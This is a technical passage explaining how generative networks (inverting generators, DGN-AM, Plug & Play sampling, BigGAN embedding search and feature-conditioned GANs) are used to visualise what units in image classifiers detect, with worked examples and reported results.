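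When Nguyen and colleagues removed the adversarial loss, the images became clearly blurrier, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox got noise. The results may differ because the two tests kept different losses. Nguyen and colleagues removed the adversarial loss from the version with four losses, which included the extra comparison at fc6.

Adding noise to h with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the mean fc6 activation had little effect on the picture, even though the generator had been trained without noise. Nguyen and colleagues offer several possible reasons: the encoder and the generator were not trained together, fc6 describes the whole image rather than its local details, and the adversarial loss may pull many slightly different vectors towards the same realistic image.

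This tolerance is useful in a search, because G can turn a somewhat unrealistic vector into a natural picture, but it is a drawback when the aim is to see the effect of one unit. Dosovitskiy and Brox found a similar property in their earlier generators, which they trained with the image loss alone. When they set every non-zero activation in fc6 to the same value, the reconstruction hardly changed, so the generator relied almost entirely on which units were active rather than how active they were. If the same is true of a generator for the penultimate layer, raising unit 2 from 0.5 to 1.9 could leave the image almost unchanged, even though it more than doubles the "lawn mower" score. Switching on a unit that was at zero might change the image more.

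Training on reconstruction also helps prevent mode collapse. Every training photograph has its own vector, and the image and feature losses are large if G cannot rebuild the photograph from that vector. Nguyen and colleagues see this as one reason their generator could cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### Which layer to invert

Reconstructions get worse with depth. These are the pixel errors of the generators trained with all three losses:

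| Inverted layer | Number of activations | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| conv5, after pooling | 9,216 | 43% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 55% |
| fc7 (penultimate) | 4,096 | 61% |
| fc8 (class scores) | 1,000 | 63% |

Images rebuilt from conv5 are nearly perfect when the activation vector comes from a real photograph. In activation maximisation, however, the search has to create the whole vector, and the fully connected layers work better. Nguyen and colleagues ran DGN-AM with generators for conv3, conv5, fc6 and fc7. The two convolutional layers typically gave pictures full of repeated fragments, while the two fully connected layers gave coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best images.

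They propose two explanations, which could both be true. One is that each activation in a convolutional layer depends on only a small part of the picture, so the search has to adjust the parts separately, and no single activation determines whether the picture shows one robin or four. Activations in a fully connected layer depend on the entire picture and can represent the number, size and position of objects, so all the pixels change together. The other explanation is that convolutional layers have many more activations, which makes good vectors harder to find.

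The first explanation has some independent support. In *Inverting Visual Representations*, Dosovitskiy and Brox rebuilt images from vectors partway between those of two photographs. The conv5 images looked like one photograph laid over the other, while the fc6 images morphed smoothly from one to the other. They also made random vectors by sampling each activation separately. The images from conv5 resembled abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers were much more realistic.

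The second explanation fits conv3, which has 64,896 activations, better than conv5, which after pooling has only about twice as many as fc6. Neither explanation accounts for why fc6 works better than fc7, since the two layers have the same number of units and both cover the whole image. The lower pixel error at fc6 suggests that its vectors give G more information for rebuilding the image.

To make an image for a unit in the penultimate layer, the user can choose a generator trained on fc6 or one trained on the penultimate layer itself. The fc6 generator gives better images, but the user has to search for an fc6 vector that activates the unit. The penultimate-layer generator lets the user set the unit directly and get an image in one pass, but the values of the other units must be chosen with care. Dosovitskiy and Brox tried the crudest setting with their early generators, activating one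 unit and setting all the others to zero. For units in fc8, which represent classes, the images looked roughly like the average of all photographs of the class, and only some were recognisable.

### What the penultimate layer discards

Images rebuilt from fc7, the penultimate layer, preserve the colours and rough positions of large objects, although a classifier has no obvious need to record position and often no need to record colour. Even the class scores retain colour. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and blue, the classifier labelled the three versions "pomegranate", "Granny Smith apple" and "croquet ball", and the images rebuilt from the scores had the right colours. Setting the five highest scores to zero made little difference, so most of this information was in the small scores of the other classes.

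The vector does not preserve the exact position of fine details. It can indicate that an image contains grass, for example, but not where each blade lies. To estimate how much information is lost, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained comparison networks in which the encoder was also trained, solely for accurate reconstruction. Images rebuilt from the fully connected layers of these networks were much closer to the originals. The difference shows roughly how much information CaffeNet discards because it was trained only to label images correctly.

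The generator fills such gaps with whatever was typical in its training photographs. In the same paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained a generator to rebuild images from HOG, a hand-designed description of edges, instead of a classifier's activations. They computed HOG from greyscale images, so it contained no colour information, but the generator still gave sky, sea, grass and trees plausible colours, which were usually correct. Grass around a rebuilt lawn mower may have been added in the same way.

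An inverting generator also fills in the details missing from h in only one way. It is a fixed function of h, so the same vector always gives the same image, even though many photographs could have produced that vector. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that giving G random noise as a second input does not produce varied images with their loss, even if the discriminator also receives h. The training data contain only one photograph per vector, and no loss term encourages G to produce a second image. The image and feature losses penalise any departure from that photograph, so G minimises the loss by ignoring the noise. Training a generator to use its noise input requires a different method.

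ResNet-50 has a unit that responds to both lipsticks and boars. A generator trained to rebuild images from activations would produce one image for each activation vector, perhaps of a lipstick. To get a boar, the user would also have to change the other activations, for instance by starting from the vector of a different photograph.

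## Searching the generator's input for images that activate the feature

With an inverting generator, showing a feature becomes a matter of finding the right feature vector. DGN-AM finds one by gradient ascent.

### The DGN-AM algorithm

The search adjusts a code h, a vector with one number for each of the 4,096 units in CaffeNet's fc6 layer. The weights of the generator and the target classifier stay fixed.

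1. Start from a random code h.
2. Generate the image G(h), run it through the target classifier and read off the activation a(G(h)) of the chosen unit.
3. Backpropagate from the unit through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the code.
4. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and shrink it slightly towards zero.
5. Clip every number in the code to its permitted range.
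6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds and output the last image.

Written as a formula, the search looks for

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

Nguyen and colleagues found that a small penalty, λ = 0.005, worked best. The third step removes most of the noise seen in pixel-based searches. The pixel gradient still contains noisy patterns that would raise the activation, but the generator cannot produce most of them with a small change to its code, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient for h.

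Nguyen and colleagues clipped each fc6 unit's activation to between 0 and 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that unit's activation when validation photographs are run through the encoder. The lower limit is zero because activations in this layer cannot be negative. Clipping improved the images substantially, but because it treats each unit separately, it still allows unrealistic combinations of values.

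Nguyen and colleagues chose the remaining settings (λ, the number of rounds and the step size) by random search, keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They could not have chosen by activation, because they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. Anyone following this procedure should record the final image's activation, since the clearest image may not activate the feature strongly.

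When the target is a class, there is also a choice between its score s_c and its probability p_c. DGN-AM normally maximises the score. The slope of the log probability is

∂ log p_c/∂x = ∂s_c/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂s_j/∂x

where the sum runs over all classes. The second part lowers the scores of competing classes, so evidence shared by "lawn mower" and "tractor" counts for less. The slope of the plain probability is the same expression multiplied by p_c. With 1,000 equally likely classes at the start, this makes it a thousand times smaller, which may be why earlier researchers got poor images from it.

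The images that maximised the scores for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. When Nguyen and colleagues optimised the softmax output instead, they got different patterns for the two, but could not yet fully interpret these patterns.

### Target classifiers that differ from the encoder

The generator was trained to invert CaffeNet, but the search can use any classifier that passes a gradient back to the image. Nguyen and colleagues tried two others trained on ImageNet: GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, and a 50-layer ResNet. The images were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for the ResNet. GoogLeNet's top five guesses include the right class for 88.9% of photographs and the ResNet's for 93.3%, so poor accuracy does not explain the worse images.

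A generator built on CaffeNet's features may work better for networks that compute similar features. Alternatively, the gradient may deteriorate as it passes through a deeper network. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the ResNet is both the deepest of the three networks and the least similar to CaffeNet.

Results on other datasets suggest that image quality depends on how closely the classifier's architecture resembles CaffeNet's. The generator produced clear images for the scene classifier, which was trained on different photographs but had nearly the same architecture as CaffeNet. Images were less sharp for a network that recognises human activities in video frames. Its architecture was heavily modified, but its training pictures were also less like ImageNet's.

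So a poor image of a unit in a modern classifier may be weak evidence about what the unit detects. Training a new inverting generator for each classifier would avoid the mismatch, but Nguyen and colleagues considered this impractical to do routinely.

### Why different starting points give nearly the same picture

For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, DGN-AM kept producing close-ups of a single plant against a green background. Different random codes changed little more than the number of flowers and the viewing angle. ImageNet's cardoon photographs are much more varied, but the nine that most activate the class unit are also close-ups of this kind.

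The objective rewards only the highest activation. Suppose a close-up and a field of cardoons both activate the feature strongly, at 30 and 22. A search that reaches the field continues as long as a small change raises the activation, so it may end at the close-up. Searches differ only in their random starting code, and the penalty on ‖h‖ pulls every code towards the same point. A search could still stop at a lower peak, but the cardoon images suggest that this rarely happens with fc6 codes.

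Even fifty runs of DGN-AM therefore give little idea of the range of things that activate a unit strongly.

### Sampling instead of maximising

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the search for one best code with a procedure for drawing many good ones. A code should be drawn often if it is typical of photographs and if its image fits the condition, such as belonging to class c:

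p(h | c) ∝ p(h) · p(c | G(h))

Here p(h) measures how typical the code is, and p(c | G(h)) is the probability the target classifier gives to class c. Each step of the sampler changes the code by three terms:

h_new = h + ε₁ (R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂ log p(c | G(h))/∂h + noise with standard deviation ε₃

The ε₁ term moves the code towards typical codes, the ε₂ term moves it towards codes whose images meet the condition, and the noise helps the search move from one kind of image to another. The rule comes from Langevin sampling, which draws samples by following the slope of a log probability while adding noise. The standard method ties the step size to the amount of noise and rejects some of the steps. Nguyen and colleagues accept every step and set the sizes of the three terms separately, which worked better but means the samples follow p(h | c) only approximately.

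The function R is a denoising autoencoder, trained to remove random noise from a vector. It can supply the first term because of a known result:

(R(h) − h)/σ² ≈ ∂ log p(h)/∂h

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose a unit's activations across photographs follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and a denoiser learns with noise of 0.1. Given the value 2, the denoiser should return about 1.96. Values that high are rare, so the noise probably pushed the true value upwards. The formula gives −0.038/0.01, or about −3.8. The exact slope of log p(h) at 2 is (1 − 2)/0.25 = −4. The small correction thus points towards typical values, and its size tells the sampler how steeply the probability rises in that direction.

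DGN-AM is a special case of this rule. If we assume that codes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the first term is simply a pull towards zero. With ε₁ = λ, ε₂ = 1 and no noise, the update becomes

h_new = (1 − λ)h + ∂ log p(c | G(h))/∂h

This constant shrinkage corresponds to a penalty on ‖h‖², whereas the original DGN-AM formula has ‖h‖. It relies on the crude assumption that codes are typically near zero, but a code of all zeros is not typical of photographs. Activation maximisation in pixels without a prior fits the same scheme, with pixels replacing h and only the second term left.

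### Which denoiser works

Nguyen and colleagues first applied the rule to pixels, using an image denoiser. The images grew blurry, and hundreds of steps changed them only slightly. A seven-layer denoiser for fc6 codes let the sampler move faster, but the images looked much like DGN-AM's and were no more varied. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this denoiser modelled the codes poorly.

The generator followed by the encoder made a better denoiser, R(h) = E(G(h)). The first term then pulls the code h towards the code that the encoder computes from the generated image. That code tends to be more realistic than h.

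The version with the best images used a generator trained without noise, and step sizes of ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. With ε₃ this small, the search adds practically no noise, so the variety in its images must come largely from the first term. More noise made the images worse and did not reliably speed up the movement between different kinds of image. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first term, a search for "planetarium" stayed with one building. A small amount of the term was enough to move the search from one planetarium to another, but too much produced generic images that no longer showed planetariums.

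The formula for R assumes a denoiser trained on noisy codes, and this generator was not trained that way. The derivation gives a reason why such a term might help, but the evidence that this version works comes from the generated images.

### Quality and diversity

Nguyen and colleagues compared images from the sampler with ImageNet photographs and with images from AC-GAN, an earlier GAN that generates images of a requested class. Inception accuracy is the share of images that a separate classifier, Inception, assigns to the intended class. MS-SSIM measures how similar pairs of images within a class are, so lower values mean more variety. The last column counts the classes that are more varied than the least varied class of real photographs.

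| Images | Width in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception Score | MS-SSIM | Classes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
| Sampler | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| Sampler, reduced in size | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | not reported | not reported | 847 |

The accuracy is the most useful figure for feature visualisation. The search followed AlexNet's gradient, but Inception also classified most of the images correctly, so most of them are not patterns that fool only AlexNet. The sampler does less well on diversity. At the same size, more of AC-GAN's classes pass the threshold, and real photographs are far more varied than the images from either method.

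The table does not include DGN-AM, so the evidence that the sampler gives more varied images than DGN-AM comes from comparing images side by side. The difference is easy to see, but in some of these comparisons the DGN-AM images came from long runs with a constant step size and looked slightly worse than those made with the original, carefully tuned settings.

Searching a generator's input can still produce fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, and searched for images to match a given caption. Many of the results were reasonable, but some were unrecognisable and still scored highly for their caption. The method also drew people and giraffes badly, neither of which is a category in the generator's training set.

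### Results for hidden units

Nguyen and colleagues also used DGN-AM to make images for hidden units (those in the layers before the class scores) throughout CaffeNet. They compared these with images from an older method that used total variation and started from averages of real photographs. The two methods often showed the same feature for a given unit. DGN-AM produced more realistic colours and textures, except in images of human and animal faces, which were poor.

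In another method, people label the region of a photograph that activates a unit. When DGN-AM was compared with this method on a scene classifier, both led to the same conclusions for the units shown. For a unit that people had labelled as a detector of TV screens, the DGN-AM images also showed people on the screens.

In fc6 and fc7 of the scene classifier, however, the images seemed to blend different objects. This makes images for units in the penultimate layer hard to interpret. The unit may respond to several things, or the search for a single maximum may have combined several things that each raise the activation a little.

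The sampler can help separate these cases because it returns many images for one unit. A hidden unit has no class probability, so Nguyen and colleagues applied a softmax across all channels at the same position in the layer and used the chosen channel's share as the condition. For each unit, they ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded images where that share was below 0.97, and displayed 400 of the rest.

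Channel 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer was already known as a face detector. The images generated for it included human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks and houses with windows that resemble eye sockets. The houses are the most valuable result because they suggest a mistake that the label "face detector" would not predict. Photographs of such houses would be an easy way to test this. The 0.97 threshold means that the channel was far more active than the others at that position, but it may not have been highly active compared with its own usual level.

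The method can also track how one unit changes during training. DGN-AM images for CaffeNet's "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue ocean early on, and gradually changed to the clothing itself at around 300,000 training steps. An accuracy curve would not have shown that the classifier learned the background first.

### Activating two features at once

A user may want to know whether two features can appear together, or what one looks like in the presence of the other. Adding the two activations is the obvious objective, but it often fails. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the search produces a pepper and no candles. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the difference:

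h* = arg max [a₁ + a₂ − λ‖h‖ − γ|a₁ − a₂|]

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two units for the image G(h), and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one image shows only a pepper and has activations of 30 and 0, while another shows a pepper and a candle and has 13 and 13. The plain sum prefers the first image, by 30 to 26. With γ = 0.5, the first drops to 15 and the second stays at 26.

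The appropriate size of γ follows from the formula. When a₁ is the larger activation, the activation terms sum to (1 − γ)a₁ + (1 + γ)a₂. If γ is below 1, raising the stronger unit's activation still increases this sum. If γ is exactly 1, the sum is twice the smaller activation, so only the weaker unit matters. If γ is above 1, suppressing the stronger unit increases the sum, which is rarely desirable.

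All this assumes that equal activations mean equally strong features. If two units in the penultimate layer have different activation ranges, it is better to divide each activation by its unit's 99th percentile before comparing them.

Some of the resulting images transferred the colour of one object to another. For example, "goldfish" with "brambling", a small finch, gave a red brambling. Others put both objects into one scene, such as a brambling on a dining table, or merged them, as in a bird with a gazelle's horns. Sometimes the second unit changed the context in which the first appeared. "American lobster" with "candles" gave people eating lobster from a plate, and "prison" with "candles" gave a prison at night. Such images can reveal contexts that the single-unit search misses, but they do not show that the classifier treats the two features as related, because the search optimised for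 both at once and the generator had to fit them into one picture.

### Searching a GAN trained without the classifier

DGN-AM needs a generator built from the features of some classifier, but an ordinary GAN can be trained without them and used with any classifier that accepts the same kind of input. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) tried using an ordinary GAN in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, with sound instead of photographs. Their target classifier decides whether a 1.6-second piece of music contains singing. Its input is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, so the method also applies directly to images.

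The GAN had learned to generate spectrograms of pop music from 128 random numbers. The search optimises this latent code z:

z* = arg max [a(G(z)) + λ log p(z)]

where p(z) is the bell-shaped distribution from which the GAN's codes came during training. For this distribution, log p(z) is −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so the second term again pulls the code towards zero. Mishra and colleagues used the output unit's value before its conversion to a probability. The probability reached 0 or 1 after very few steps, which left almost no gradient to follow.

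They tried 27 combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and ranked them automatically. For each combination, they generated 50 examples and recorded the activations. They did the same for the 50 training excerpts that activated the unit most, and computed the distance

D = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

where m is the mean activation, s its standard deviation, and r and g stand for real and generated. If the real excerpts had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated ones 5 and 1.5, D would be 1 + 1 = 2. The measure penalises examples that activate the unit too weakly and also those that activate it far more than any real excerpt does. The comparison of standard deviations is there to discourage sets of near-identical examples.

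The best combination had a distance of 1.65, the median one 35.9 and the worst 1,558. The best took 100 small steps, so each example stayed close to its random starting point and the set remained varied. The worst took 1,000 steps, each ten times as large, and reached activations of up to 78 with spectrograms unlike any real music.

Its λ was 0.001, the lowest value tried. A typical code has ‖z‖² of about 128, so the penalty was only about 0.06, while the search raised the activation by roughly 4.5 to 6.5. With a penalty this small, the realism must have come mostly from the generator and from stopping the search early.

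In four examples, maximisation raised the activation from −0.5, −0.94, 1.55 and −3.47 to 5.83, 5.52, 6.10 and 2.96 respectively, and minimisation lowered all four to between −6.2 and −7.3. The maximised sounds had more of the harmonic structure of a voice, less deep bass and few drum hits, while the minimised ones had stronger drums and bass. A pair of maximised and minimised images is easier to interpret than isolated images because both come from the same starting code.

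The ranking agreed with how the best, median and worst settings looked to Mishra and colleagues, who left a proper listening test for later. However, D depends only on activations, so fifty fooling images whose activations had the right mean and spread would get a perfect score. The measure can therefore shorten the list of settings, but someone still has to look at the results.

### When the generator has never seen the class

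A generator may add grass to an image of a lawn mower because its training images often showed the two together. One remedy is to use a generator trained without images of the class, so that anything specific to the class has to come from the classifier.

Despraz, Gomez and colleagues (2017) did something close to this in *Towards a Better Understanding of Deep Neural Networks Representations*. Their target was VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, and neither of their generators was a GAN. One was the second half of a denoising autoencoder trained only on pictures of dogs. The other started with random weights and had seen no pictures at all. The loss, which the search minimises, was

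L = −a_c + λ Σ a_j + R

where a_c is the score of the chosen class, the sum covers all the other classes and R is a penalty that keeps the values moderate. Despraz and colleagues replaced negative scores with zero. Otherwise the search could lower the loss by pushing the other classes further and further down, without making the chosen one more visible.

With the dog generator, the search adjusted only the 3,200 numbers that scale its input, and R was 0.1 times the length of the vector they form. With the untrained generator, the search adjusted all 5.2 million parameters for each image, and R penalised the weights of the three colour channels to prevent oversaturated pictures. The untrained generator repeated fragments of the object across the image in unrealistic colours. The dog generator produced better colours and more structure, but blurred the details because it had been trained with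 a squared pixel error.

Despraz and colleagues judged their images only by eye, and the images were less detailed than DGN-AM's, but some of them are stronger evidence about the classifier. The images for "crib" and "cradle" contained a baby, those for "miniskirt" showed bare legs, and those for "harmonica" and "tench" (a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera) showed fingers. Pictures of dogs may include a few hands, but a generator trained on them would not learn to put babies in cribs. The same biases appeared less clearly with the untrained generator.

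With a GAN, the results are sharper. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, used BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet. Its generator receives random noise z and a class embedding e, a list of 128 numbers that determines which class to draw. Li and colleagues kept the generator fixed and searched for a new embedding:

e* = arg max E[log p(c | G(e, z))]

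The average E runs over many noise vectors, so the search has to find an embedding that activates the feature for all of them. That embedding can then generate many images instead of one. An optional term rewards embeddings for which different noise vectors give different images. It divides the distance between two images (or their features) by the distance between their noise vectors. Each search took 200 steps, and finding five embeddings took at most an hour on one graphics processor.

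Li and colleagues compared the new embeddings with the best-matching ImageNet classes for 50 scene classes from Places365, none of which BigGAN had learned. The new embeddings lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 53.15 to 41.25 and raised the share of images that a scene classifier recognised from 17% to 49%. For "hotel room", the best-matching ImageNet class was "quilt", which produced beds with blankets. The new embedding added lamps and windows.

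The 49% somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the same ResNet-18 scene classifier steered the search and measured the accuracy. A preliminary test on ImageNet classes raises a more serious concern for feature visualisation. Li and colleagues steered the search with four different classifiers, including AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained to resist noise, and saw no substantial differences between the images. These classifiers surely differ in what they have learned, so if their images look alike, the images mostly reflect what the GAN has learned about the class.

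Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization* that when a GAN's training images contain nothing of the target class, a search in that GAN tends to return whichever other class activates the target unit most. The hotel rooms are consistent with this because, although ImageNet has no hotel room class, its photographs contain plenty of beds, lamps and windows, which a new embedding can combine.

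Their method, ProbeGAN, trains a new GAN with activation maximisation in its objective instead of searching the input of a finished one. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had already described ordinary GAN training in a similar way, with the generator learning to raise the activation for its target class and the discriminator penalising unrealistic images. ProbeGAN's generator receives the class as input and is trained with two discriminators. One judges images of the classes present in the photographs, and the other judges images of all classes together without being given a label. Images of the missing class can then take their general naturalness from the photographs and their distinctive features from the classifier.

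Zhang and colleagues report much higher image quality for unseen classes than the methods they compared theirs with. Unlike a search in an existing GAN, their method requires a new round of GAN training.

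## Training a GAN with penultimate-layer activations as its condition

A feature-conditioned GAN receives random noise z as well as a feature vector h, so it can generate many images for the same h, whereas an inverting generator gives only one. The GAN also needs no search.

### The procedure

The target classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Run the training photographs through the target classifier and store the penultimate-layer vector h of each. For a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, this takes about 11 gigabytes at four bytes per number.
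2. Draw a stored vector h and fresh noise z, and generate the image G(z, h).
3. Give the discriminator the photograph together with its own h, and the generated image together with the same h.
4. Update the discriminator to tell the two pairs apart, then update the generator to make this harder. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
5. After training, take the vector of one photograph and change one coordinate. Generate images from the original and the edited vector, using the same few noise samples for both.

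If the training also flips or crops the photographs, the classifier has to compute h from the altered versions, or the pairs won't match.

The results of step 5 can be arranged in a grid. In the invented lawn mower example, unit 2 would be 0.5 in the top row and 1.9 in the bottom row, and each column would use one noise sample z. Differences within a column come from the edit to unit 2. Only z changes along a row, so h determines whatever stays constant. If every image in a row has grass but the mower is sometimes red and sometimes green, h determines the grass but not the mower's colour.

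This reading is valid only if the classifier produces the requested activations for each image and the generator uses the noise. Even then, a fence may appear in every sample only because all the training photographs with similar activation vectors contained one.

### The generator's loss

For one vector and one noise sample, the loss is

L_G = −log D(G(z, h), h) + λ ‖E(G(z, h)) − h‖²

where E is the target classifier up to its penultimate layer. The first term is the adversarial loss. The second is a feature loss, which runs the generated image through the classifier and compares the result with the vector that the user asked for. There is no image loss because, as with inverting generators, it would teach the generator to ignore z.

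The feature loss can be low even when the edit has no effect on the generated image. Suppose an image misses each of ResNet-50's 2,048 requested activations by 0.1. The feature loss is then 2,048 × 0.1², or about 20.5. If unit 2 instead stays at 0.5 when the edit requested 1.9, the loss rises by only about 2. Dividing each unit's error by that unit's standard deviation stops units with large values from dominating the loss, but the edited unit is still only one of 2,048. It makes sense to give that unit extra weight, and to report its error separately in any case.

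The weight λ has no standard value because the right value depends on how the software scales the two terms. In *Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2016) chose weights that made the terms similar in size and found that these weights needed little further tuning. If λ is too small, the generator can produce images that don't depend on h, while too large a value makes the images less realistic and the generator may match the activations through patterns that people cannot see.

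### Ways to enforce the condition

The simplest way to give the discriminator h is to concatenate it with the discriminator's input or with the output of one of its inner layers. But this doesn't force the discriminator to use h. Early in training, generated images are so poor that the discriminator can reject them without h, and the generator then gets no signal about the condition. Huang and colleagues also suspected that the extra input makes the discriminator needlessly complex and training less stable. A common way to make the discriminator use h is to also train it to reject mismatched pairs, each consisting of a real photograph and another photograph's vector.

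Durall, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Conditioning on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used mismatches without giving the discriminator h. Their generator receives features from an intermediate layer of a classifier, joined to noise, and their discriminator judges pairs of images. It learns to accept two real images with similar features, and to reject two real images with dissimilar features or any pair that contains a generated image. The generated image belonged to the same class as the requested vector in 68% of cases for CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and in 90% to 94% for faces divided into men and women, where guessing would give 50%. The method can therefore usually produce an image of the right class, but it is too imprecise for setting one unit to 1.9, because the discriminator only learns whether two images are broadly alike.

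A projection term builds the comparison into the discriminator's last step. Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, introduced it for class labels and obtained much better ImageNet images with it. With h in place of the label, the discriminator's raw output is

(V h) · φ(x) + ψ(φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the image, V is a learned matrix that maps h to a list of the same length, and ψ is a small learned function. The dot product measures how well the image fits h, and ψ measures how realistic the image is regardless of h.

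When the condition is a continuous vector, the dot product alone rewards images whose features overshoot the requested values, a problem that labels don't have. If the requested value of a feature is 2, an image in which the feature is 2 gets a dot product of 4, and one in which it is 4 gets 8. If ψ subtracts half the square of the feature, the totals become 2 and 0, so the exact match scores higher. The discriminator can learn such a correction, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for every unit.

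A third option is to give the discriminator a second output, or head, that predicts h from the image. The head learns from real photographs, for which h is known, and the generator is trained to produce images from which the head predicts the requested vector. However, the head only approximates the target classifier. If it has learned to predict the grass unit's activation from the amount of green in the picture, the generator can produce green carpets for which the head predicts a high activation but which barely activate the real unit. AC-GAN has a head of this kind for class labels, and it tends to produce images that are easy to classify and fewer of the less typical ones.

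The feature loss uses the frozen classifier itself rather than an imitation of it. This makes it the most direct check for feature visualisation, because it measures the activations in question. However, it lets the generator exploit the classifier's weak spots, and it does not measure realism. *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) replaces the discriminator with the frozen classifier. Its generator learns to produce an image for each class or, in the middle layers, for each channel. Without a discriminator trained on photographs, its objective does not directly reward natural-looking images. A sensible default is therefore to use a discriminator for realism and the frozen classifier for the activations.

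### Getting the generator to use the noise

With a strong feature loss, the generator can simply learn one good image for each vector and ignore z. Huang and colleagues observed this when they trained GANs to reverse a small classifier whose penultimate layer is called fc3. One generator produces an fc3 vector from a class label and noise, and a second produces an image from that vector and more noise. The second, a feature-conditioned GAN, ignored its noise once they added the feature loss, which they call the conditional loss.

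Their solution was an extra network Q that tries to recover the noise from the generated image:

L_ent = ‖Q(G(z, h)) − z‖²

If the image doesn't depend on z, Q's best prediction is the mean of z. With 100 noise values of variance 1, the loss would then stay near 100. Training both G and Q to lower this loss forces G to include information about z in the image.

They call this the entropy loss because it raises a lower bound on the variety of images for a given h. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a quantity is. Once h and z are fixed, so is the image, and therefore

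H(image | h) = H(z) − H(z | image, h)

The last term is the uncertainty about z that remains once the image is known. Up to scaling and a constant, Q's error is an upper bound on this uncertainty, so a smaller error means there must be more variety.

The bound does not say that the variety will be visible, since a faint pattern could be enough for Q to recover z. In the experiments it was visible. Huang and colleagues gave the entropy loss a weight of 10 and the other two losses a weight of 1. They then tested the losses on CIFAR-10 in a single GAN with class labels instead of fc3 vectors:

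| Losses or model | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 6.16 |
| Adversarial and conditional | 5.40 |
| Adversarial and entropy | 5.40 |
| All three | 7.16 |
| Two stacked generators, all three losses | 8.59 |
| Real photographs | 11.24 |

The GAN trained with only the adversarial and conditional losses produced a single image per class. The GAN trained with only the adversarial and entropy losses did not collapse in this way, yet both had an Inception Score of 5.40. The Inception Score therefore does not show whether a generator uses its noise. A safer test is to generate several images from one condition vector with different noise and compare them.

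Shocher, Gandelsman and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Pyramid for Image Generation*, reward differences between images directly. They generate two images from the same features with noise vectors z₁ and z₂, and add the loss

L_div = ‖z₁ − z₂‖ / (‖G(z₁, h) − G(z₂, h)‖ + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the two images become twice as different, the loss roughly halves. It rewards any difference between pixels, including differences that contradict h, so the feature loss has to keep the variation within bounds. Shocher and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 0.1.

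Another approach changes the training data. Dosovitskiy and Brox had traced the problem to having only one photograph per vector. *Instance-Conditioned GAN* (Casanova, Careil and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each vector a neighbourhood of photographs whose vectors point in the most similar directions, 50 of them on ImageNet. When the discriminator receives h, its real example is a random photograph from h's neighbourhood. The discriminator can now easily detect a generator that always returns the same image for h, because the real images for h differ.

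Variety on COCO-Stuff, a collection of complex scenes, was measured as the average perceptual distance between two images made with the same condition. The paper's best-quality model scored 0.74, compared with 0.56 and 0.21 for two earlier methods that train with one real image per condition. Those methods receive a layout of labelled boxes instead of a feature vector, so the neighbourhoods may not account for all of the difference.

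Using a neighbourhood makes it harder to show a particular unit. Suppose unit 2 has an activation of 1.9 for a photograph of a mower, but averages 1.2 across the photograph's 50 neighbours. The real images paired with this vector then mostly have lower values, and the generator learns to produce images like them. Casanova and colleagues use no feature loss that would correct this. The similarity measure also ignores the length of the vectors, so a neighbour can have the same pattern of activations at half the strength. A smaller neighbourhood would follow h more closely, but with only five neighbours the images became less varied. For feature visualisation, I expect neighbourhoods to work better with a feature loss added, although the experiments did not include that combination.

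### What stays constant across samples

When the noise affects the generated images, the samples can show what information a penultimate layer retains. Huang and colleagues held one fc3 vector fixed and varied the noise. Images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects kept their coarse outline, while the lighting and background clutter changed.

Shocher and colleagues used a single generator to compare layers of a VGG-16 classifier trained to recognise scenes. At most training steps, the generator received the features of one randomly chosen layer, so it can later produce images from any of these layers. Samples from the fourth block of convolutional layers kept the geometry and textures, and varied only mildly in lighting and colour. Samples from the fully connected layers varied much more. The shape of a road, the position of an island and the architecture of a castle all changed, but the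 castle still had small windows and towers, in new places. They infer that the fully connected layers preserve texture and local structure but mostly not global shape.

That conflicts with the inverting generators, whose images from CaffeNet's penultimate layer kept the rough positions of large objects. The difference between the classifiers may fully explain the conflict. But the diversity loss also rewards the generator for moving objects, and a feature loss with a small weight may not stop it from moving an island even if h encodes the island's position. Running every sample through the classifier and discarding those whose activations differ too much from h would help distinguish the two explanations.

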